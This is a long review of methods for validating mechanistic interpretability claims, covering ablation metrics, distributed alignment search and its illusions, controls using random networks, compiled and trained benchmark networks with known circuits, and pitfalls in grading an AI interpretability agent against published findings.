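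They studied two kinds of attention head. They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, much as Olsson and colleagues had done. The other kind, function-vector heads, carry a compact summary of the task. To score a head for this role, they did the following:

1. They averaged the head's activation over prompts with ten correct examples of a task.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was.
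3. They inserted the average activation and measured how much the model's output moved towards the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score, or about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B for each. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating induction heads could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the effects, they repeated the ablations while leaving the top 2% of the other kind intact.

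They mean-ablated 1–20% of the heads. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks with 100 prompts each, and calculated the loss-based score on 10,000 ordinary texts.

| Heads ablated, leaving the other kind intact | Few-shot accuracy | Loss-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | about the same drop as for random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | more effect than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters |
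| Function-vector heads | a large drop, especially in larger models | less effect than induction heads in models above 345 million parameters |

The two metrics therefore rank the heads in opposite orders, although the gap on the loss-based score shrinks as models get larger. The smallest models don't fit this pattern. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and in models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither kind affected the loss-based score much more than random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with earlier work mainly to the metric, but also to the overlap between the two kinds of head and to earlier studies' use of small models.

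To avoid judging the function-vector heads on the tasks that had identified them, they split 37 existing tasks at random, using 26 to score the heads and 11 to test the ablations, and added eight new tasks to the test. This guards against picking heads that only look good on particular tasks. But the function-vector score is still higher for heads that help produce right answers on few-shot prompts, and few-shot accuracy measures much the same thing. The induction score has no such connection to few-shot accuracy.

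That gives function-vector heads an advantage when few-shot accuracy is the standard, but it didn't guarantee the result. Inserting a head's activation shows that the head can help restore an answer, while ablating the head shows whether the model's accuracy depends on it, and other heads could have made up for the loss. The finding is good evidence about few-shot learning in these models, but it doesn't show that Olsson and colleagues were wrong about the improvement they measured.

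### The case for precise measures

A measure that makes no assumptions about the mechanism would avoid some of these problems, but it would often be too blunt to test an explanation. For example, logit difference can show that a head matters for an answer without showing what the head does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state the operation they think a component performs and use it to predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change, and which will stay the same.

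They illustrate this need with research on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a bird's song, which suggests that the region is essential for singing. But the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions that depend on it, so the disrupted song did not isolate what the region itself does.

A specific prediction can also be useful when it fails. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis so that researchers can't quietly weaken a claim when it falls short. It credits this practice with three of its most useful results, including the finding that, near the end of training, attribution patching estimates tended to run opposite to the measured effects of patching.

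This defence holds when the hypothesis predicts something that a plausible rival doesn't. Exchanging the two inputs' weights was a weak test of the coset algorithm, because the order of permutations matters and almost any successful network should fail after the exchange. Neurons for the same coset also had similar output weights, which was better evidence because the matrix account didn't predict it.

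It also helps to apply the measure where the mechanism is known to be absent, as Wu and colleagues did with addition modulo 53. McDougall and colleagues ran a weaker control by applying their copy-suppression formula to other heads. Without such a control, a high score may only show that the measure is easy to satisfy.

### How often do researchers choose a metric after seeing the results?

No published study seems to have measured whether a metric built around an expected circuit can confirm a wrong one. The closest evidence shows how much choice researchers have in their methods. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) analysed IOI in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of search method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric and other settings, all taken from published software. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most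 and how widely the computation is spread.

Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit, and two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The choice of metric made the largest difference, but the statements still differed 59.4% of the time when the metric was held fixed. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

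These figures cover one model and one task, and they give every combination equal weight, although researchers may have good reasons to prefer some settings. They therefore don't estimate how often published claims are wrong. The comprehensiveness metric also almost always produced a circuit and made up 52% of the final results instead of the planned 25%. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the figure fell to 27.1%.

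Audits of published papers haven't filled the gap. Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and found that the papers often report a validation metric instead. But Lin and Liu didn't examine when researchers chose the metric. They selected their first ten papers deliberately and say the result doesn't estimate how common the problem is. An extension to 30 papers relied on abstracts and other summary information.

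Freedom to choose a metric is not evidence of misconduct. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that flexible analysis can produce false positives even when researchers aren't consciously fishing for a result. The choices researchers report may also explain little of the variation in their results. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues that compared analyses from independent teams. The choices they could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Measuring how often interpretability researchers choose a metric after running their experiments would require records of every metric they calculated and when, or plans filed beforehand to compare with the finished papers.

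## Can a fitted measure find the expected mechanism in any network?

In the dispute over cosets, researchers designed their measures by hand. Another common approach is to train part of the measure to fit the hypothesis. If the fitting is unrestricted, the measure can give a near-perfect score even to a network with random weights.

### One swap in an addition

Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. As in causal scrubbing, researchers match each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network's activations, and they call this matching a map. Under this definition, the network carries out the algorithm if changing one of these parts has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

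*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the MIB benchmark in which the algorithm adds two-digit numbers. The algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and sets a carry variable to 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9.

1. For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91.
2. For 18 + 11, the ones digits add up to 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29.
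3. If the algorithm runs on 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, the tens digit drops by one and the answer is 81.

The researchers then make the same swap in the network. They run it on 18 + 11, store the part of the activations that supposedly holds the carry, and insert it into a run on 27 + 64. The network passes if it answers 81, which is the wrong sum but matches the algorithm's answer after its own swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

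IIA also needs a baseline. When both sums have the same carry, the algorithm predicts no change, so a swap that has no effect still counts as a success. If half of the test pairs have matching carries, a network that adds correctly will score about 50% even if the map points to an irrelevant part of it.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses the algorithm's answer after the swap but not its variables or inner workings. Two different algorithms whose answers match on every tested swap will therefore get the same score.

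### How training finds the map

A variable like the carry may not have a neuron to itself, so researchers often look for it along a direction in the space of activations, which can involve many neurons at once. To swap only what lies along a direction v of length 1, they calculate how far each activation extends along v and replace that amount:

patched activation = base activation + (source amount − base amount) × v

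Here the base is the run they alter (27 + 64), and the source is the run that supplies the new value (18 + 11).

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. The researcher chooses the algorithm, the variable, a place in the network and the number of dimensions to swap. DAS makes swaps on many training pairs and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to make the network more likely to give the algorithm's answer. Only the map changes, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026). The researcher then calculates IIA on pairs outside the training set. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of dimensions.

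The training targets come from the hypothesis, so the search optimises for any directions that make the network behave as predicted. A high IIA shows that such directions exist, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the network normally uses them. Lin and Liu note that this conclusion also depends on the search having found a real alignment and not a statistical artefact.

In the first DAS experiments, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a perfect alignment with a variable for lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's), but they could break the representation down into parts that encoded which words were present. A perfect score for a variable therefore didn't show that the network represented it as a single unit.

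### A direction that works only when patched

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can also find a variable in a part of the network that doesn't use it. Their construction combines two directions. The value along the disconnected direction differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect later parts of the network. The value along the dormant direction can affect the output but is the same on both prompts. Patching along either direction alone therefore does nothing. Patching along their sum uses the difference along the disconnected direction to change the value along the dormant one, which changes the output.

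They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and returns its input. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output (2 × unit 2 + unit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, unit 3 patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along the sum of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

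Both patches turn the output into 5, so a test based on outputs can't distinguish them.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The variable was whether the indirect object comes before or after the subject. In the published circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 send this information to the Name Mover Heads in layers 9 and 10. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity can't affect the output.

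Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in the hidden units of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They split each direction into a part that can affect later components and a part that can't. For the residual stream, they counted only effects on where the Name Mover Heads attend.

They measured success in two ways:

fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

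interchange accuracy = share of patches after which the model predicts the other name

If a patch lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.87, the FLDD is about 47%. An FLDD above 100% means the model on average prefers the other name. The two prompts in each pair always had the names in opposite orders, so a patch that does nothing scores about 0% on both measures.

| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
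|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unreadable part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unreadable part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its unreadable part, as the two-direction construction predicts. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. It was also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Mover Heads' attention from one name to the other, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

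The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, whether or not the model uses those layers for the task.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

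Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is that a network's inputs produce only some of the possible patterns of hidden activity, and those patterns need not avoid the directions that later layers ignore. A faithful representation can therefore have a large part that later layers ignore, and removing that part may weaken a patch even though nothing is wrong with the original direction.

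They use the toy network as a counterexample. Unit 3 plainly carries the signal, but the readable part of its direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction would also count as an illusion under this test.

The result depends on how the readable part is scaled. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the whole one-dimensional space that the readable part spans, which means first scaling the vector to length 1. The output is then 5, and unit 3 passes, but so does the illusory direction, because its readable part points the same way. The toy network therefore shows that the test can fail to distinguish faithful directions from illusory ones, but not that it rejects faithful ones.

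In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also question the strength of the evidence. They regard an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the sentences right and their own work on the Alpaca model often gave an IIA of around 85%. They add that FLDD can be large even when a patch barely changes the model's output. If there are only two possible names and a patch lowers the probability of the right one from 0.505 to 0.5025, FLDD is about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer.

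Makelov and colleagues had defended FLDD by arguing that several components often contribute to an answer together, so three components with this effect could jointly change it. Both arguments are reasonable. FLDD is better for detecting a partial contribution, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is better for testing whether a variable controls the answer. The MLP direction is evidence that a partial effect can mislead, but it would not have misled anyone who required a high IIA.

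A second, weaker experiment in the 2023 paper tested factual recall. It trained a separate direction in GPT-2 XL for each pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The reply objects that this tests only an algorithm that returns the source prompt's answer, and that a direction fitted to one pair will probably not work on others. This objection is serious, but it doesn't apply to the IOI result.

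When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got almost the same numbers, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two groups' disagreement is about what the MLP direction means. Wu, Geiger and colleagues accept that such directions will be common but treat them as facts about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could contain two meaningful subspaces that normally cancel each other out, but they think this is unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random MLP weights. That seems the stronger argument, since a direction that exists regardless of training is poor evidence of what the MLP has learned.

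### Maps without limits

DAS normally uses a rotation, which is a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer gives each input a different activation, so no information about the input is lost.
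- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why this works. Since 27 + 64 and 18 + 11 have different activations, a flexible enough map can identify each sum from its activation and label it with the right carry. After the swap, the map has to turn the altered labels back into an activation, and this can be one that makes the network answer 81. The map then works as a look-up table, which only requires the network to preserve the input and be able to produce the answer. A perfect IIA is therefore no evidence of how the network adds.

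The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this with maps made from reversible neural networks. In their first task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With a linear map, IIA for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network kept them in earlier layers. With a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network kept them. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

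One hypothesis was that the network copies the first vector into a variable. Its IIA stayed near 50%, about chance, with every map. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the map was too small to use it.

The second task was IOI, with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, although those models couldn't do the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

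### What a linear restriction adds

With a linear map, the largest Pythia model's IIA rose roughly in step with its own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. The restriction made IIA informative again, because the untrained model no longer passed. But researchers who use a linear map have to assume that the network stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though some small recurrent networks do. Linear maps also sometimes gave a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have done part of the task themselves.

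*Parasite Features* shows that a linear map can also support a false hypothesis. Like the 2023 construction, it links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that steers the output, but the model may use both directions for other purposes. To see how much the choice of map matters, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, d, is −1 for one kind of input and +1 for the other. The second, s, changes the answer only if it moves by 5.

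With a rotation, swapping along one direction can move s by at most 1, half the difference in d, so the answer stays the same. A general linear map can instead use the coordinates d and s − 2.5d. Swapping the first while keeping the second changes d by 2 and therefore s by 5. The swap now controls the answer, even though d and s were unrelated in the network.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that suitable linear maps exist whenever the model has two such directions and the inputs are well enough separated. They proved a version of this result for rotations under stricter conditions. They tested the idea with a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a sentence's verb should be singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb. A rotation alone had a weaker effect.

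The carry variable is a more worrying case because a model could plausibly use it to add. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Rotations had failed to align the carry, but the more flexible map succeeded. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions this map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The model therefore barely needed these dimensions to add, although the researchers acknowledge that other parts of it may have compensated.

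They also propose a check for parasite features. They moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For gender and the carry, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular one controlled the output.

In the earlier dispute, they mostly side with Makelov and colleagues, but for a different reason. They think a feature is unfaithful if it joins two causally unrelated directions, whether or not later layers can read both. This avoids the reply's objection about unreadable parts, but they define "causally unrelated" only informally. Gender obviously shouldn't determine a verb's number, but for the carry, the judgement rests on the geometry and the small effect of ablation.

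Researchers could limit how much a map stretches activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations with linear maps that can't increase the length of any vector in either direction. A limit like this would exclude the map in the calculation above, but the result for rotations means it wouldn't exclude every parasite feature. The paper proposes the limit to compare networks, not to prevent false alignments.

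### Random networks and other controls

Researchers can also run the same analysis on networks that are known to lack the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without the proper statistical correction found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The equivalent for a neural network is to randomise its weights, repeat the whole analysis, including any training, and compare the scores:

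p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If they all match it, p is 1. By this test, a perfect IOI score for a trained model would be worthless, because random Pythia models also give near-perfect IOI alignments.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. They used 100 randomised networks for each task:

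| Property and model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, BERT | every layer does better | no layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | large effects | only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Location of a named place, Pythia-160M | far better, even at the input embeddings | clearly better in the final layers |

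For the third task, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the activations after the random layers still explained about 38%. With guessing as the baseline, the later layers would have seemed to add information that was already in the input.

The experiments tested probes, not DAS, but Méloux and colleagues argue that IIA needs the same treatment. Researchers usually report IIA as a single number, although it depends on a sample of pairs and often on a search with random elements. The controls needn't take much compute. For example, researchers can randomise one block of the network or shuffle the labels without training another model.

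A random network is still a weak control. It probably has no direction that reliably changes a sum by ten, so the false carry variable in Llama could easily score higher. A better control for that case is to run the same search with a hypothesis known to be false of the trained model, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did with gender and verbs. If the false hypothesis scores as well as the one being tested, the map is too flexible.

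Testing on unseen inputs can show that a map has memorised its training examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained and tested their IOI maps on separate sets of names, IIA on the new names was low, so those maps had not learned a general rule for the order of names. But this kind of test cannot detect a map that activates a dormant pathway in a consistent way. The MLP direction from 2023, for example, worked on new names and new templates.

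## How can a measure be checked against a known answer?

Testing a measure on a randomised network shows whether it gives high scores when the mechanism is absent. Researchers also need to know whether the measure picks out the right circuit when there is one. They can't check this directly in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows its true circuit. To get a network with a known circuit, they can compile a program into its weights, or train it so that it has to use a circuit they chose beforehand.

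### Networks compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the compiler that produced the small models with known circuits used in several of the earlier tests. The researcher writes a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. One program in the paper sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller. That count gives the number's place in the sorted list. In the list 3, 1, 2, two numbers are smaller than 3, so 3 goes last.

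Tracr converts such a program as follows:

1. It turns the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable could take.
2. It makes an MLP layer for each operation that works on one position at a time, and an attention head for each operation that moves information between positions.
3. It arranges these parts in layers so that each one runs after the parts it depends on.
4. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and fills in the weights.

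In the sorting model, the first attention head and MLP layer count, the second attention head moves the numbers, and the last MLP layer does nothing. A search method that includes this last layer in the circuit has made a mistake.

The correct circuit in a compiled model is known with certainty, but the model is unlike a trained network. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and its variables never share dimensions, whereas variables in trained networks often do. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. A method that fails on them has a problem, provided that the test defines the correct circuit using the same ablation as the method. The first tests on the X-Proportion model did not meet this condition.

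Lindner and colleagues also tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original had a separate dimension for each possible position in the list, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a number along one dimension. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though they had trained only the projection.

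### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the other it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They assigned each part of the program to a part of the new network and trained the network with three penalties:

- **Behaviour.** The network pays a penalty for wrong answers on ordinary inputs.
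- **Agreement after a swap.** The researchers replace a variable in the program with its value from another input, and make the matching replacement in the network. The network pays a penalty if the two then give different answers.
- **Strictness.** They make the same kind of replacement in a component outside the circuit. The network pays a penalty if this changes the answer.

The paper adds the strictness penalty to an earlier training method. Without the penalty, components outside the circuit came to influence the output during training, even though the components inside responded correctly to every swap.

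The resulting networks look much more like ordinary ones. On one task, the KL divergence between the distribution of weights in an MLP layer and that of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr model. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC at many thresholds and mean-ablated whatever it rejected. Across five tasks, the remaining accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr models. But the networks are still very small, and each does only one task, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks.

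The built-in circuit is also known only for the kind of swap used in training. In the 16 models studied most closely, replacing a component outside the circuit with its value from another input almost never changed the answer, but setting it to zero sometimes did. In the model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the outputs. The strictness penalty allows outside components to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes.

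Even the correct circuit can fail a standard faithfulness test. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the built-in circuits, accuracy was between 63% and 100% on the 14 tasks with categories as answers. On the two tasks with numerical answers, it was 52.5% and 0%. The 0% is partly due to a strict marking rule, since 84% of that model's answers were within 0.25 of the original but few were within the permitted 0.05. Training had also replaced only one outside component at a time, so the models could have learned backups that matter only when several components are missing. To discourage such backups in the 69 models added later, Gupta and colleagues replaced a random half of the outside components together.

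The 16 models gave a clearer comparison of search methods than published circuits had. ACDC recovered the built-in circuits significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, although the two had seemed about equal on published circuits. EAP did badly, but gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every swap test. EAP's poor result may therefore not apply to ordinary models.

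### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the faithfulness score ranks the better of two circuits higher. Both circuits are already available, so a poor search method can't explain a wrong ranking. The tests use ten InterpBench models and four published circuits from language models, for IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and acronyms.

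They gave each circuit two scores, measured on separate sets of 100 prompts:

F = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's)

Q = share of answers on which the circuit, under resample ablation, agrees with the full model

F is the faithfulness score being tested, calculated with resample, mean and zero ablation. Q is the held-out standard, always calculated with resample ablation, using replacement values from three other prompts for each test prompt. For the greater-than task, Q instead measures how often the circuit names a later year, whether or not the model names the same year.

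A pair of circuits is misranked if the circuit with the higher Q has the lower F. Suppose circuit A agrees with the model on 95% of answers and has an F of −0.30, while circuit B agrees on 90% and has an F of −0.25. Choosing by faithfulness would select B, whose agreement is 5 percentage points lower. Geng and colleagues compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit would normally do better on both scores.

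They first generated circuits by randomly swapping components of the reference circuit for components outside it, replacing from one component up to 75% of the circuit. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks and 0.7–16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. On the greater-than task, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, so faithfulness ranked the circuit with the lower Q above the other in more than half of the pairs. The average loss in Q among misranked pairs also rose, from 1.2 to 25.5 percentage points.

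They then compared circuits found by real search methods, always pairing two circuits from the same method and task. Edge-SP is subnetwork probing applied to edges. The table gives the results for the four language-model tasks.

| Method | Misranked under resampling | Under mean ablation | Under zero ablation | Average loss in Q when misranked under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
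| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Changing the metric made little difference to the misranking rate. Across the four methods, the rate under resampling was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still compute normally during the test, but some of their inputs come from other prompts, averages or zeros. One circuit may happen to perform better on these unusual inputs without being a better account of the intact model.

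To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model, making the same restorations for both circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of restorations that made faithfulness rank the circuit with the higher Q above the other, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically 17 connections into a single component.

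### Is the held-out score the right standard?

These results assume that Q is the better guide, but researchers chose Q too, and it uses resampling. This matters most when comparing ablations. When Geng and colleagues calculate F under zero ablation and Q under resampling, some of the misranking is just disagreement between the two ablations. If they had calculated Q under zero ablation, faithfulness under resampling might have looked worse. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on greater-than is good evidence that the ablations rank circuits differently, but it doesn't show which ranking is right.

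Under resampling, F and Q use the same kind of ablation, so this objection doesn't apply. But F compares whole distributions and Q compares only the top answer, so the two can reasonably give conflicting results. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but the wrong answer. A circuit that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has the right answer but a KL divergence of 1.57. If the goal is to reproduce the model's uncertainty, the first circuit is better, even though its answer is wrong under Q.

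Many of the differences are also tiny. Q for IOI is computed from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so one answer changes it by 0.33 points. When faithfulness under resampling was higher for one of these edited circuits than for the published IOI circuit, the edited circuit's Q was 0.33 points lower on average. Because F and Q use different prompts, chance alone could produce such reversals.

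The misrankings with large losses are more convincing. Among the edited language-model circuits, Geng and colleagues found 333 pairs that faithfulness misranked under resampling with a loss of at least 5 points, about 12% of the misranked pairs but only 0.7% of all pairs. The finding is a good reason not to choose between two circuits on a small difference in faithfulness. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness often ranks a much worse circuit higher, at least under resampling.

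The restoration experiment has a similar limit. Geng and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked on both sets of prompts. It would help to know how often the same procedure can turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. If this happens easily, the 96 reversals mainly show that rankings are sensitive to context. The researchers also acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't compute alone.

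Q can't identify the true mechanism either. EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the built-in circuit on nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, and an equal one on the tenth. Circuits with different Qs must be different circuits, so in these models the highest agreement doesn't identify the circuit that the network learned in training. Geng and colleagues accept that the failure they have shown is in ranking circuits by behaviour, not by mechanism.

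### Published circuits as an answer key

A built-in circuit is known because someone put it there. A published circuit is the conclusion of an investigation that may have been mistaken.

Such an answer key can be weak. In Geng and colleagues' test, the docstring circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of answers, while circuits of the same size from Edge-SP averaged 37%. The built-in InterpBench circuits scored at least 97%. The published IOI circuit scored 99%, but when Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-2 small's components one at a time, some outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP layer, which the published circuit doesn't cover, changed nearly every answer.

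Grading a circuit by its overlap with a published one also ignores which parts the two have in common. Hanna and colleagues examined this in their 2024 study of EAP-IG, by comparing circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured overlap as

overlap = number of components in both circuits / number of components in either circuit

They then ran each circuit in a pair on the other's task. Overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86), but much of that correlation came from pairs with very low or very high overlap. The circuits for naming a word's category and for matching capitals to countries had an overlap of 0.58. The word-category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the word-category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so no rule based on it could have predicted both results.

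High overlap with a reference circuit can rule out that a search found something entirely different from what earlier researchers found, but it doesn't establish that the circuit works. A circuit could share 999 of the reference's 1,000 edges and still fail if the missing edge connects the input to the first MLP layer. A circuit with low overlap may still work.

### Grading an AI agent against published findings

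Published work is even less reliable as an answer key when the investigator is an AI system. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent ran its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with those in the papers.

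The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which Claude interpreted a fixed set of results without choosing any experiments. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the grades.

Some of the published labels were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this result would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

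Claude had also memorised the IOI circuit. When asked about it without being shown any experimental results, Claude listed the heads by number and described their roles. This memorisation was not apparent from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task and usually avoided the original paper's terms. For other tasks, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

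To test whether the Claude agent used its evidence, they mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy on IOI fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so memory can't explain all of the agent's performance. With less shuffling, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern in the results or because it was relying on memory.

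Networks with built-in circuits could provide answer keys that no model has seen. Gupta and colleagues assigned each attention head in the program to a random head in the same layer of the network. Researchers could make a new key by repeating the training with a new assignment. They would still need to guard against guessing, since an agent might infer the algorithm from the task.

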